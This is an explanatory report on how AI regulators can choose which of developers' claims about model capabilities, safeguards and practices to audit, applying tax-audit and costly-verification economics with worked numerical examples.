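# Choosing Which AI Developers' Claims to Audit When Verification Is Costly

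## Why would a regulator choose its audits from developers' own claims?

Regulators of artificial intelligence learn most of what they know about a model from its developer, the company that trained it. The developer ran the tests, holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and keeps the records of who approved its release. A regulator can make the developer state what it knows and can send experts to check whether a statement is true. But experts are scarce and their work takes at least weeks, so the regulator has to pick which statements to check. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s for borrowers, insurance customers and taxpayers, and their tools apply, with some adjustment, to AI developers.

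In this report, a *claim* is any statement a developer submits or publishes about a model's capabilities or safeguards, or about the developer's own practices. An *audit* is a costly check of whether a claim is true, made by the regulator or someone acting for it.

### What developers claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called on AI developers to make checkable claims, meaning statements precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. More than 80 AI organizations had by then published ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anyone followed them. Five of the paper's six examples of developers' claims are promises about future conduct. One of these, that the company will act in line with society's interests, is too vague for any auditor to refute. Another is that the company will keep to the data protocols it has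 specified, and an auditor can compare its conduct with those written protocols. The paper acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified.

A regulator deciding what to audit will mostly meet three kinds of claim. A developer may say that a model falls below a capability threshold, for instance that it cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It may say that a safeguard works, such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious code. Or it may say that its staff followed a practice, such as running the safety tests that company policy calls for or getting a review board's approval before release. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report on all three to governments. For practices, this includes cases where a company's procedures failed or where it never adopted them.

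Auditors test each kind of claim differently. They test a capability claim by trying to draw the capability out of the model, a safeguard claim by attacking the safeguard, and a claim about practice by reading logs and interviewing staff. In a capability claim, the developer asserts that the model cannot do something. An auditor can refute that with a single success but cannot be certain it is true even after many failed attempts.

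Every claim concerns a fact that the developer knows and the regulator does not. Economists call this fact the developer's *type*. In the simplest case there are two types, because the developer's model is either high-risk or low-risk.

### Which way claims bend

A developer that tells a regulator its model is dangerous can expect extra safeguards, delays, and perhaps lost sales, so it has a reason to understate dangerous capabilities. It also has a reason to overstate useful capabilities to investors and customers, who pay for them. Regulators and buyers both want to hear that safeguards work, so a developer gains by overstating its safeguards to both.

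*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the people who judge whether a system is too risky to release work for a company that is competing on capability, speed and market position. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. The paper also argues that careful developers pay for real precautions, while less careful ones can make similar safety claims for less money. A buyer who cannot tell the two apart has no reason to pay the careful firm more. These incentives give developers a motive for misstatement, but the arguments don't establish how often developers act on it.

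The same capability is often both useful and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software is valuable to a security team, but that skill also counts against its developer under a threshold for cyberattacks. The developer therefore has reason to describe the model as powerful in a sales pitch and limited in a regulatory filing. Both descriptions might be accurate, since the threshold may concern a harder task, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided. Still, a wide gap between them gives a regulator a lead that takes little work to find. A developer might exaggerate the danger in an interview to impress investors, but it has less reason to do so in a formal declaration that triggers expensive duties, which makes formal claims useful for choosing audits.

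### Why not check everything?

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that regulators may respond to developers' private knowledge by demanding weights, training procedures and other information, but that trade-secret protections often obstruct such demands. Even if a developer handed over everything, someone would still have to examine it.

Auditing is slow. In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The lightest covers a single system and takes from a few weeks to a few months. The second takes at least months. The third would take years, and the fourth would look for active attempts at deception. Brundage and colleagues do not think either of these is feasible yet. Governments have trouble hiring and keeping people who can do this work. Developers also change their systems all the time, so a finding that was correct when it was made can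 be misleading within days or weeks.

A tax authority must sample because it faces millions of filers. One could object that an AI regulator oversees so few developers that it could audit them all. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributes the models that EU law treats as posing systemic risk to "a handful of companies". The *SB 53 FAQs*, written about a draft of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models), could name only two developers, OpenAI and xAI, publicly known to meet that draft's tests of computing power and revenue. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) draws a comparison with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities.

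The objection is right about firms, since a regulator with the legal power could reasonably look at every frontier developer every year. (California's legislature considered requiring independent audits from 2030, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters gave up that requirement, among other things, to address opposition.) But an inspector still has to decide what to inspect within each company. Brundage and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers have many systems: successive snapshots of a model in training, variants with different later training, research models for internal use, preview builds for partners, versions adapted to single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The number of models is likely to grow too. A legal note on JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above California's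 computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Suppose five developers each have ten model versions and make three claims about each version. At 2 million dollars an audit, auditing all 150 claims once would cost 300 million dollars, and the next round of updates would put much of that work out of date. So the regulator has to choose among claims rather than firms. Having few firms helps, because an inspector who keeps returning to one company learns where to look, and a lie about one model casts doubt on what the company said about the others. Having few firms also carries a danger that the same paper calls portfolio blindness, where auditors give the flagship product a clean result and miss a riskier system at the same company.

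A regulator could choose which claims to audit at random, or it could wait for outside signals such as user complaints, press reports or independent research. Waiting for these signals works acceptably for products on sale. But Kwon and Casper observe that when a company uses a model only internally, no outside users or competitors can notice anything, and the developer's own reports are nearly all the regulator has. Under the California and New York laws, those reports are summaries that the state must take at face value.

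The idea that a report can determine whether anyone checks it goes back to Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. He wanted to explain ordinary debt. A firm knows what its project earned, but an outside investor can find out only if someone bears the cost of verification. Before the project pays off, the two agree on which outcomes will lead to verification and what the firm will pay in each case. Townsend showed that they do well to choose something like a bond, in which the firm pays a fixed sum and its books are examined only if it declares that it cannot pay. Insurance works similarly, since the insurer examines the losses that customers report and ignores those who report nothing. The paper gave its name to *costly state verification*, the branch of economics that studies contracts and rules when one party knows a fact and others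 can check it only at a cost.

### How much auditing honesty takes

The following example applies this to AI, using invented figures, with sums in millions of dollars. Each developer knows whether its own model is high-risk, but the regulator knows only that 30 in every 100 models are. The law requires every developer to declare its model either high-risk or low-risk, so none can stay silent or answer vaguely. A developer that declares high risk must install safeguards that cost 20, so a developer that gets away with a false low-risk claim gains 20, written G. A developer caught in a false claim must install the safeguards and also pay a penalty, F, of 80. An audit costs the regulator 2, written c, and is assumed for now to always uncover the truth.

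For the developer of a high-risk model, the costs are these:

| Declaration | If the regulator audits | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (true) | 20 | 20 |
| Low risk (false) | 100 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the regulator audits a low-risk claim. Lying then costs the developer p × (G + F) on average, and telling the truth costs G. Lying does not pay as long as

p × (G + F) ≥ G, which is the same as p ≥ G / (G + F).

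This *deterrence condition* requires the expected loss from a false claim to be at least as large as the gain. With the numbers above, p must be at least 20 / 100, or 20%. At exactly 20% the developer is indifferent, and the usual assumption is that it tells the truth. The denominator includes G because a developer caught lying pays for the safeguards as well as the penalty. If it paid only the penalty, the regulator would need to audit 25% of low-risk claims (20 / 80).

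The condition does not include the cost of an audit or the share of high-risk models. These affect what the regulator spends and how much harm it prevents, but a developer deciding whether to lie considers only G, F and p. The necessary chance of an audit depends heavily on the penalty. If the penalty rose to 380, a 5% chance would be enough. With no penalty, the regulator would have to audit every low-risk claim, because a liar who was caught would pay only what an honest developer paid at the start. The gain from lying matters just as much. If safeguards also delayed the launch, so that honesty cost 80 instead of 20, the necessary chance of an audit would rise to 50%. Developers with the most to lose from honesty are therefore the hardest to deter, and a real regulator could not calculate the right chance from a formula because it would not know each developer's G.

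The derivation also assumes that the developer cares only about average cost and that it can and will pay the penalty. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) explicitly requires enforceable and collectible fines for its result on truthful reporting. A start-up that would go bankrupt at 30 does not effectively face a penalty of 80. Finally, the derivation assumes that the developer knows its type. A developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless will declare low risk at any value of p, and a penalty can at most give it a reason to test harder before it declares.

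Even so, the example shows how claims can help a regulator choose its audits, because the threat of an audit makes them informative. Without audits, all 100 developers declare low risk, 30 of them falsely, so the declarations carry no information. Once the chance of an audit reaches 20%, the 30 with high-risk models declare high risk. The regulator can believe them, since no developer would pay 20 to declare a low-risk model high-risk, and it can use its audits on the other 70.

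Auditing is one of several ways to learn what someone else knows. In *signalling*, the informed party moves first, and its action reveals something about its type. For example, a developer might pay for an outside audit that no law requires, expecting that rivals with something to hide will not. In *screening*, the uninformed party moves first by offering a set of options, and the other party's choice reveals something about its type. A regulator might let developers choose between costly safeguards with few inspections and lighter safeguards with many.

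The audit threat depends on *commitment*, the regulator's ability to bind itself in advance to an auditing rule and then follow it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) includes a case close to the example, in which an agency commits to its audit rates before anyone reports, pays for each audit and penalizes the misreports it detects. When the rule succeeds, all 70 low-risk claims are true, and each audit costs the regulator 2 to confirm what it already believed. As *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* explains, a regulator that expects truthful reports has no incentive to pay for a check once the reports are in. Without commitment, it will skip the audits, and developers who foresee this can go back to declaring low risk.

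## Which claims should be checked if the regulator can commit to a rule?

A regulator that can commit first chooses an *audit rule*, which sets the probability of auditing each claim a developer might make. The simplest rule gives every claim the same probability. Under a *report-dependent rule*, the probability varies with the claim, and most research on costly state verification is about how it should vary.

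### Leaving costly claims alone

A developer has reason to make a false claim only if it would leave the developer better off than the truth. So the regulator can ask, for each possible claim, who would gain by making it falsely. In the example of the 100 developers, nobody gains by falsely declaring high risk, so checking such a declaration wastes money. The regulator should audit only low-risk claims and check 20% of them, the rate that the deterrence condition requires.

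Since 70 of the 100 developers declare low risk, the regulator carries out 14 audits at 2 million dollars each:

| Audit rule | Audits per 100 developers | Cost per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 100 | 2.00 |
| 20% of all claims | 20 | 0.40 |
| 20% of low-risk claims, no high-risk claims | 14 | 0.28 |

All three rules keep developers honest. Most of the saving comes from sampling, which the penalty of 80 makes possible. Reading the reports first saves another 0.12 per developer, or 30% of the cost of sampling blindly, because 30% of the claims are admissions that need no check. This extra saving grows with the share of high-risk models. If 90% of models were high-risk, the report-dependent rule would cost 0.04 per developer, compared with 0.40 for blind sampling. If only 5% were, it would cost 0.38, so reading the reports first would save little.

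The same test applies to other kinds of claim. A developer gains by claiming that a safeguard works, so the regulator needs to threaten to audit that claim. But it has no reason to invent a breach of its own safety procedures, so the regulator can believe it when it admits one, unless it is admitting something small to hide something worse.

The 14 audits find no false claims because they deter developers from making them. If the audits stopped, 30 high-risk models would be released without safeguards. Someone reviewing the programme's results wouldn't see this benefit, only 28 million dollars spent and no false claims caught.

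### Cut-offs and random audits

Many reports give a value on a scale, such as an income. A *cut-off rule* means checking every report on one side of a threshold and none on the other. Townsend's bond follows such a rule, with the fixed payment as the threshold.

Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, applied the idea to tax. Earlier models had assumed a fixed probability of detection, whatever the taxpayer reported. Reinganum and Wilde compared that policy with one that audits anyone whose reported income falls below a cut-off. They found that cut-off rules never do worse than random audits and sometimes do better, whether taxes are lump sums or proportional to income. When taxes and fines are lump sums, cut-offs are also the cheapest way to get truthful reports. DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022) similarly summarize the early theory as showing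 that, if the tax authority can commit and taxpayers care only about their average income, the rule that raises the most revenue generally involves a published threshold below which the audit risk jumps.

These results seem to conflict with the 14 audits above. A cut-off rule would check all 70 low-risk claims, at a cost of 1.40 per developer, and developers would be no more honest than under the 0.28 rule. Part of the conflict comes from using "random" in two senses. The random policy that Reinganum and Wilde rejected gives everyone the same chance of an audit, while the 0.28 rule is random only among developers that claimed low risk.

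The rest comes from how much a liar has left to lose. If a taxpayer who owns exactly 10 owes a flat tax of 10, reporting 9 lets them keep 1 unless they are audited. An audit can take at most 10, which they would have paid anyway had they been honest, so only an audit that is certain to happen deters the lie. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, prove a version of the cut-off result in which nobody can pay more than they own. A developer with enough money does have more to lose, because the regulator can take 80 from it on top of requiring the safeguards.

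Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, show exactly when an efficient scheme needs random audits under the same limit on payments. A scheme is efficient if the authority could not collect as much from everyone with less auditing. An efficient scheme uses no randomness if and only if the authority demands one fixed sum from everyone who has it and takes everything from those who don't, as a lender does. This condition doesn't depend on how wealth is distributed.

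The regulator therefore has a reason to vary the audit rate with an AI developer's ability to pay. If a start-up can lose only 30 in total, the regulator must check 20/30, or 67%, of its low-risk claims. If it can lose only 20, the regulator must check all of them. Border and Sobel note that a tax collector can sort people by something it observes, such as occupation, and then apply the rule within each group. An AI regulator could do the same using developers' balance sheets.

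Border and Sobel's main result concerns an authority, such as a tax collector, that doesn't know people's wealth but can set both their payments and the audits. They assume that audits always reveal the truth, that people care only about their own expected wealth, and that the authority never hands out more than it took. In the efficient schemes, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and the highest report is never audited. People whom an audit shows to be honest get some of their money back or, at worst, pay the same as they would have without the audit.

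Their worked example has three levels of wealth and an audit cost of 1. The best scheme is this:

| Reported wealth | Share of people | Payment up front | Chance of audit | Refund if the audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 2 | 20% | 2 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.2 | 0% | none needed |

This scheme brings in 1.10 per person after the cost of audits, compared with 1.00 for the best cut-off scheme with the same numbers. The difference comes from the middle row. The authority can demand the full 2 up front because honest people with 2 have a chance of getting everything back. This makes the middle report less tempting to someone who has 3. By claiming to have 2, they would keep 1 four times out of five, which is worth 0.8 on average, the same as they would keep by being honest.

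A regulator could copy this with a deposit. Suppose a developer must pay 5 with every low-risk claim and gets it back, with a bonus, only if an audit confirms the claim. A liar loses the 5 for certain and another 100 if audited, so an audit rate of 15% is enough to deter it. If the refund and bonus total 33.3, honest developers break even on average. The cost of audits falls from 0.28 to 0.21 per developer.

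Larger deposits lead to absurdly large rewards. With a deposit of 19, a 1% audit rate would be enough, but each honest developer the regulator audited would receive 1.9 billion dollars. Border and Sobel faced the same problem and capped rewards because they thought people would stop believing the offer beyond some point. Even a reward of 33 million dollars for telling the truth would be hard to get through a legislature. Border and Sobel doubt, for example, that villagers would trust bandits to leave empty-handed after going to the trouble of a search. They show that if the authority can't credibly promise to leave honest people anything after an audit, it can do as well with audits that are certain as with random ones.

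These results assume indifference to risk, a strong assumption for a small company facing a penalty of 80. Mookherjee and Png studied people who dislike risk in a 1986 draft that preceded their article *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989). Border and Sobel report that Mookherjee and Png showed in that draft that a best scheme can exist even with no limit on rewards if people's utility grows slowly enough with money, because a huge prize at tiny odds then does little to motivate anyone. Border and Sobel add that when people are risk-averse, honest taxpayers are still at least as well off after an audit, but extreme payments become wasteful. They could not say whether the chance of an audit would still fall steadily as reported wealth rises.

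Together, the results favour a cut-off when a liar who is caught ends up no worse off than if they had been honest, and random audits of the advantageous claims when penalties can go further. Random audits therefore suit large AI developers, because published cut-offs are optimal in tax only when there are limits on how much taxpayers can pay, and a company with billions in revenue does not face those limits.

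### When the regulator can only refuse

Some authorities cannot impose fines and can only withhold what an applicant wants, such as a contract or a place in a trial. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman showed in 2014 that when such an authority has one thing to give away, it can often do so without checking the winner. This holds even though the deterrence condition seems to require checking every winner, since a liar who is caught ends up no worse off than an honest applicant who loses.

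*Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2022) describes the solution, which economists call a favoured-agent mechanism. The authority names one applicant as the favourite and sets a threshold. It subtracts the cost of a check from the value that each other applicant claims. If all the results fall below the threshold, the favourite wins without a check. Otherwise, the authority subtracts the cost of a check from the favourite's claim too, then picks the applicant with the highest result and checks it.

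Suppose a health ministry will approve one of three developers to run a diagnostic model in public hospitals, and a check costs 2. From earlier trials, the ministry knows that A's model would bring benefits worth between 50 and 80, B's between 20 and 90, and C's between 0 and 100. The ministry makes A the favourite and sets the threshold at 50. If B claims 40 and C claims 45, neither reaches the threshold, so the ministry approves A without a check. If C claims 60 and A claims 55, C's claim is higher after subtracting the cost of a check from each, so the ministry checks C and approves it if the claim is true.

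No developer gains by lying. B and C can win only by passing a check, so exaggeration can't help them. A wins unchecked only when its rivals' claims are low, and A can't influence those claims. The ministry pays for a check only when a claim would overturn the default choice.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman assumed that the authority knows how likely each value is and that the applicants' values are independent. Under those assumptions, every optimal rule is a favoured-agent mechanism or a lottery over several of them. Bayrak and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the authority knows these probabilities when a decision comes up rarely. They show that an authority that knows only the range of each applicant's value can still protect itself against the worst case. It favours the applicant with the highest guaranteed minimum and uses that minimum as the threshold, as the ministry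 did with A. This choice doesn't depend on what a check costs, but it gives an advantage to the company with the longest record, because a newcomer with an equally good model has to pass a check that the incumbent may avoid.

Instead of paying for each check, an authority may have a fixed number of inspectors. If it has at least as many checks as approvals, it can check every winner, so exaggeration never succeeds. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, solve the harder case, in which approvals outnumber checks. In one example, three developers apply for two approvals and the authority can make one check. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 100, all equally likely, their solution has cut-offs at about 35 and 45. A developer claiming more than 45 wins if its claim is among the top two, and one claiming between 35 and 45 wins only if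 its claim is the highest. The authority checks one of these winners, chosen at random, and gives any remaining approval by lottery.

The lottery removes weak applicants' incentive to lie. The developer with the worst model has about a 35% chance of approval whether it tells the truth or falsely claims a high value. The rule produces an expected total value of 122, compared with 100 if the authority ignored the claims and drew lots, and 125 if it knew every value. With one check for two approvals, the authority therefore gets almost nine tenths of the improvement over drawing lots that full information would bring.

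That performance depends on each developer not knowing its rivals' claims. If the true values are 80, 60 and 20, the third developer will get nothing by being honest, and if it knew this, it would claim 90 and hope the authority checked someone else. The authority must therefore collect all the claims before any developer learns what the others said. The favoured-agent mechanism doesn't need this precaution, because under it each developer does best by being honest, whatever its rivals claim.

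Both models also assume that approving any applicant is better than approving none. A safety regulator may face AI models that it should never approve, and it would rather reject them all than choose one at random. The results therefore fit the award of contracts or places in a trial better than they fit a decision about whether an AI model is safe to release.

### More than two levels of risk

When a law sorts models into several levels, a developer can lie by a little or by a lot. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, by Das, Yu and Zhang, analyzes this case for a population so large that no single member affects the totals. Each claim brings a set benefit, and if an audit finds the claim false, whoever made it faces a penalty that depends only on the claim. A given false claim is therefore worth the same to anyone who makes it.

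The more a developer would save by making a false claim, the more often the regulator must audit that claim. If the example also has a medium risk level, with safeguards that cost 10, a high-risk developer saves 10 by falsely claiming to be medium-risk and 20 by falsely claiming to be low-risk. With the same penalty of 80, the regulator must audit 11% of medium-risk claims (10/90) and 20% of low-risk claims (20/100), and it doesn't need to audit high-risk claims.

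Now suppose the regulator audits only 12% of low-risk claims. A false low-risk claim is then worth 20 − 12 = 8 on average. Developers with medium-risk models save 10 by telling the truth, so they stay honest. Those with high-risk models save nothing by telling the truth, so they all lie and claim low risk, because a false medium-risk claim is still worth nothing. Das, Yu and Zhang prove that misreporting always has this threshold structure, in which everyone whose benefit from honesty is below the value of the best lie tells that lie, and everyone above it is truthful. For AI, this means that slightly weak auditing fails to deter the developers with the most dangerous models. The proof requires a penalty that does not grow with the size of the lie, so a law that punished larger lies more heavily could change the pattern.

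The 20% rate works only if developers that are indifferent between truth and lying choose the truth. Das, Yu and Zhang assume instead that developers settle on whichever equilibrium, or stable pattern of reports, is worst for the regulator. In their example with two equally common types, the critical audit rate is 25%. The regulator's guaranteed payoff is only 0.25 at exactly that rate, but close to 1.875 just above it. No rule is optimal, because the regulator can always do a little better by moving closer to 25% from above, but their algorithm finds a rule as close to the best possible payoff as desired. With the original two levels of risk, protecting against the worst equilibrium by auditing 20.1% of low-risk claims instead of 20% raises the cost per developer only from 0.28 to 0.2814.

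The best rule sometimes tolerates false claims. In simulations with three types, Das, Yu and Zhang found that when nearly everyone truly belonged to the most favoured type, the authority did better to let all the others claim it too. The example shows why. With 30 high-risk models in 100, the regulator spends $28 million to make 30 developers honest. With only one high-risk model, it would audit a fifth of 99 claims and spend $39.6 million to get one honest declaration. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm the model could do, and it may be if the model seriously threatens public safety.

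If a regulator does not know in advance how many models are high-risk, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* offers a learning procedure that tries different audit rules and shifts towards those that have worked. Its average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds. The procedure suits a benefits agency with weekly applications better than an AI regulator that receives a few filings a year.

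Das, Yu and Zhang show that, under two conditions, a regulator that looks at all the claims before setting its audit rates does no better than one using the best fixed rule. The full set of claims does give the regulator information. If it expects 70 low-risk claims and receives 95, it knows that some are false, though not which. But developers respond only to the audit rates they end up facing, so for any pattern of claims that an adaptive rule can support, there is a fixed rule that can support it too. The first condition is that the penalty rises no faster, in proportion, than the benefit from the claim, which is true of a penalty equal to the saving plus a fixed fine, as in the example. The second is that no single developer's claim noticeably changes the overall mix. With five developers, one false claim changes the mix by a fifth, and Das, Yu and Zhang leave the case of small populations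 open.

Adapting matters more when the regulator has a fixed number of audits. With two levels of risk, honest reporting uses 14 audits per 100 developers, but a regulator with capacity for only 14 can't rely on developers to report honestly. If all 100 declare low risk, each has a 14% chance of being checked, which is low enough that developers with high-risk models gain by lying as long as they all do it. To prevent this, the regulator needs capacity for more than 20 audits and an announced plan to use all of them on low-risk claims if too many come in. It would normally use 14 and keep the rest in reserve.

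## What changes if the regulator cannot commit to auditing?

A regulator that has not committed to auditing will be tempted to skip the 14 audits that keep developers honest, and developers who expect this will lie. But once all 30 developers with high-risk models claim low risk, 30% of the claims are false, and the regulator wants to audit after all.

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, criticized the cut-off model that two of them had built because it assumes the authority will carry out the audits it announces. They call these announcements "empty threats" when the authority would rather drop them once the returns arrive. In their own model, taxpayers first report high or low income, and the authority then decides whether auditing a given report is worth the cost.

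### Where lying and auditing settle

Suppose that catching a false low-risk claim is worth 40 to the regulator, written B. This stands for the harm that safeguards prevent once the developer has to install them, and it leaves out any fine. If a share μ of low-risk claims is false, an audit gains the regulator μ × B on average and costs c, so auditing pays only if

μ ≥ c / B = 2 / 40 = 5%.

Below 5% the regulator audits nobody, and above it the regulator audits every low-risk claim. Developers have a tipping point too, the 20% from the deterrence condition. If the audit rate is lower than that, every high-risk developer lies, and if it is higher, none does. The only combination that neither side wants to change has both of them exactly at their tipping points. Write a for the share of high-risk developers that lie. Out of 100 developers, 30a make false low-risk claims and 70 make true ones,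 so

30a / (30a + 70) = 5%, which gives a ≈ 12%.

Economists call this a mixed equilibrium. About 3.7 of every 100 developers make a false claim. The regulator audits 20% of the 73.7 low-risk claims it receives, so it catches 0.7 of the 3.7 liars and misses 2.9. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the general result that when an inspector wants compliance but would rather not inspect, the only equilibrium includes some inspection and some violation.

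Without commitment, the regulator spends slightly more on audits (29.5 million dollars per 100 developers instead of 28 million) because the liars add to the number of low-risk claims. The 2.9 lies it misses cause another 118 million in harm. The total cost is 147 million, compared with 28 million under commitment and 1.2 billion if the regulator never audited, so it keeps about 90% of the benefit of committed auditing.

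Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012) came to a similar view of INPS, the Italian agency that audits firms' labour taxes, in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*. They fitted a model without commitment to the agency's audit records and calculated that a committed threshold rule would raise revenue by only about 5%, partly because INPS was already collecting more than 80% of the maximum it could. INPS never tried the committed rule, so the estimate depends on the model being right. A safety regulator also can't average its losses over thousands of firms, as a tax agency can, if one of the 2.9 missed models might cause a disaster.

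A regulator that cannot commit might also not audit at all. Even if all 30 high-risk developers lied, auditing a low-risk claim would gain an average of only 12 (30% of 40). If an audit cost more than 12, the regulator would never audit, and every high-risk developer would lie. The same happens at the original cost of 2 if fewer than 5% of models are high-risk. Without commitment, the regulator therefore has the most trouble with rare dangers, unless finding each one is valuable enough to justify many audits that find nothing. If 1% of models were high-risk, B would have to exceed 200 to justify auditing at a cost of 2.

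Graetz and colleagues show that smaller increases in the cost of an audit raise the lying rate but don't change the audit rate. If an audit cost 4 instead of 2, 10% of low-risk claims would have to be false for auditing to be worth the cost, and 26% of high-risk developers would lie. The regulator would still audit 20% of low-risk claims, but more developers would make them, so it would carry out more audits, each at twice the price.

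Having some honest developers may not reduce the number of false claims. Graetz and colleagues include "habitual compliers", who tell the truth whatever their incentives. If half of all developers were like this, the other half would lie twice as often, about 25% of the time, and the total would not change. If they lied less, the regulator would stop auditing and lying would become worthwhile again. Habitual honesty reduces the total only when fewer than about 12% of high-risk developers are willing to lie at all. Graetz and colleagues call their version of this result provocative and warn against basing policy on it.

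### The paradox of penalties

In the mixed equilibrium, how often developers lie depends on the regulator's costs and benefits, and how often the regulator audits depends on the developers'. The penalty is a cost only to developers, so it affects only the audit rate. If the legislature doubles the penalty from 80 to 160, the audit rate that keeps developers indifferent between lying and telling the truth falls to 20/180, or about 11%, and the lying rate does not change.

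| Per 100 developers | Commitment, penalty 80 | No commitment, penalty 80 | No commitment, penalty 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rate for low-risk claims | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Share of high-risk developers that lie | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Audits | 14 | 14.7 | 8.2 |
| Undetected false claims | 0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

More lies go undetected under the harsher law. The regulator is no worse off, since the 13 million dollars it saves on audits equals the extra harm. If the regulator could commit to auditing, the same change in the law would have cut the number of audits from 14 to about 8 and kept everyone honest.

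Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same structure inside an AI system. One model, the solver, answers questions, and a second, the auditor, decides whether to have an answer checked. In the equilibrium of their basic game, the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. A heavier punishment for the solver only reduces how often the auditor checks. Raising the auditor's cost for a false alarm lowers the share of good answers. A regulator faces a similar cost if auditing an innocent developer leads to lawsuits or political trouble.

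The paradox arises only if the regulator ignores fines when it decides whom to audit. In the main model of Graetz and colleagues, the tax authority counts fines as revenue, and a higher fine reduces lying. Lying becomes independent of the fine only when they assume instead that the authority cares about the amount of hidden income it finds. In the AI example, a regulator that valued fines as much as the safeguards would gain 120 from each liar it caught, and 4.0% of high-risk developers would lie. Doubling the penalty would reduce that to 2.4%. Graetz and colleagues report that the US tax authority's research audits apparently looked for additional tax, not fines. An AI regulator that judges itself by the safeguards it gets installed would be closer to the paradoxical case.

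It also requires a regulator that can carry out all the audits it wants. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984) studied one that can't in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*. If the AI regulator can manage only 12 audits per 100 developers and the penalty is 80, it can't reach the necessary 20% audit rate even when every high-risk developer is honest. All 30 high-risk developers therefore lie, and the regulator audits as many developers as it can. With a penalty of 160, the necessary rate falls to 11%, which is within the regulator's capacity, and the number of liars drops from 30 to 3.7. A higher penalty may therefore greatly reduce lying when the regulator is understaffed.

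The two sides also might never settle into such an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues find that players who learn gradually generally don't converge to the mixed equilibrium in their game. They address this with an outer program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards. With a small language model on programming tasks, it cut hallucinations, meaning confident wrong answers, by as much as 52%. A legislature can't adjust penalties that often, so the experiment is better evidence of the instability than of a way for regulators to fix it.

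*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) makes a different case against the paradox. In a small population whose behaviour evolves, chance fluctuations can eliminate offending, and large penalties make this likely. Light penalties, roughly equal to the gain from the offence, also suppress offending, while moderate ones carry the greatest risk of it. AI developers are a small population, but the result assumes that offending doesn't return once it has died out, and a developer can start lying without copying a rival.

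### Reports on a scale

When only two claims are possible, a developer either lies or doesn't, and a small change can make every developer switch at once. Reinganum and Wilde's *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (1984, published in a journal in 1986) instead lets income vary along a range, so taxpayers choose how much to hide. The tax authority knows how incomes are distributed but not what any one person earned, and it can raise its chance of finding out by putting more effort into checking that person's report.

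In their equilibrium, the authority puts less effort into a report the higher the income it shows, even though it has not committed to doing so. It works on a report only until further effort would cost more than it recovers, so putting little effort into high reports makes sense only if little income is missing from them. Taxpayers with high incomes hide less than those with low incomes because a lower report would bring closer scrutiny. Everyone understates their income, according to the summary by Graetz and colleagues, who add that this is one equilibrium and that it requires some plausible assumptions.

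The regulator can learn from the report even though it is false. Suppose developers had to report a danger score between 0 and 100, and a developer whose model had a true score of 80 reported 75, while one whose model had a true score of 40 reported 30. The reported scores would be too low but in the right order, and a regulator that understood the pattern could infer the 80 from the 75, though it would still need an audit to prove it.

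Reinganum and Wilde distinguish this from what happens between groups. When a trait the authority can observe indicates that a group has better opportunities for high income, that group hides more income and the authority scrutinizes it more. For AI, the observable trait might be the computing power used in training. A regulator would then scrutinize developers with the largest training runs more than other developers, and within that group would look hardest at those reporting the lowest danger.

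A tight audit budget also does less harm when people can lie partially. In the two-level model, every strategic taxpayer lies if there are too few auditors, which implies almost no strategic compliance in the United States in the 1980s. Graetz and colleagues calculated in 1984 that, with a fine equal to the evaded tax, the tax authority would need to be able to audit half of all returns. It audited about 2%. In 1986 they concluded that the model predicts this collapse in compliance largely because it allows only two incomes. On a continuous scale, having fewer auditors leads to somewhat more understatement. An AI law may therefore work better under weak enforcement if it requires developers to report a score rather than a yes or no.

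### Making the threat credible

In the example, committing would require little extra auditing, because the regulator already audits 20% of low-risk claims. Graetz and colleagues observe that auditing slightly above the equilibrium rate would bring full compliance, although the tax authority would lose its income from fines. The difficulty is convincing developers that the regulator will keep auditing after they stop lying.

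A regulator can commit to auditing and still keep individual audits a surprise. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies audits of whether AI operators really remove the influence of deleted data from their models. Because such audits are commonly unannounced and undisclosed, the paper models the operator and the auditor as choosing simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices. A regulator can avoid that situation by publishing its audit rate while keeping the targets secret.

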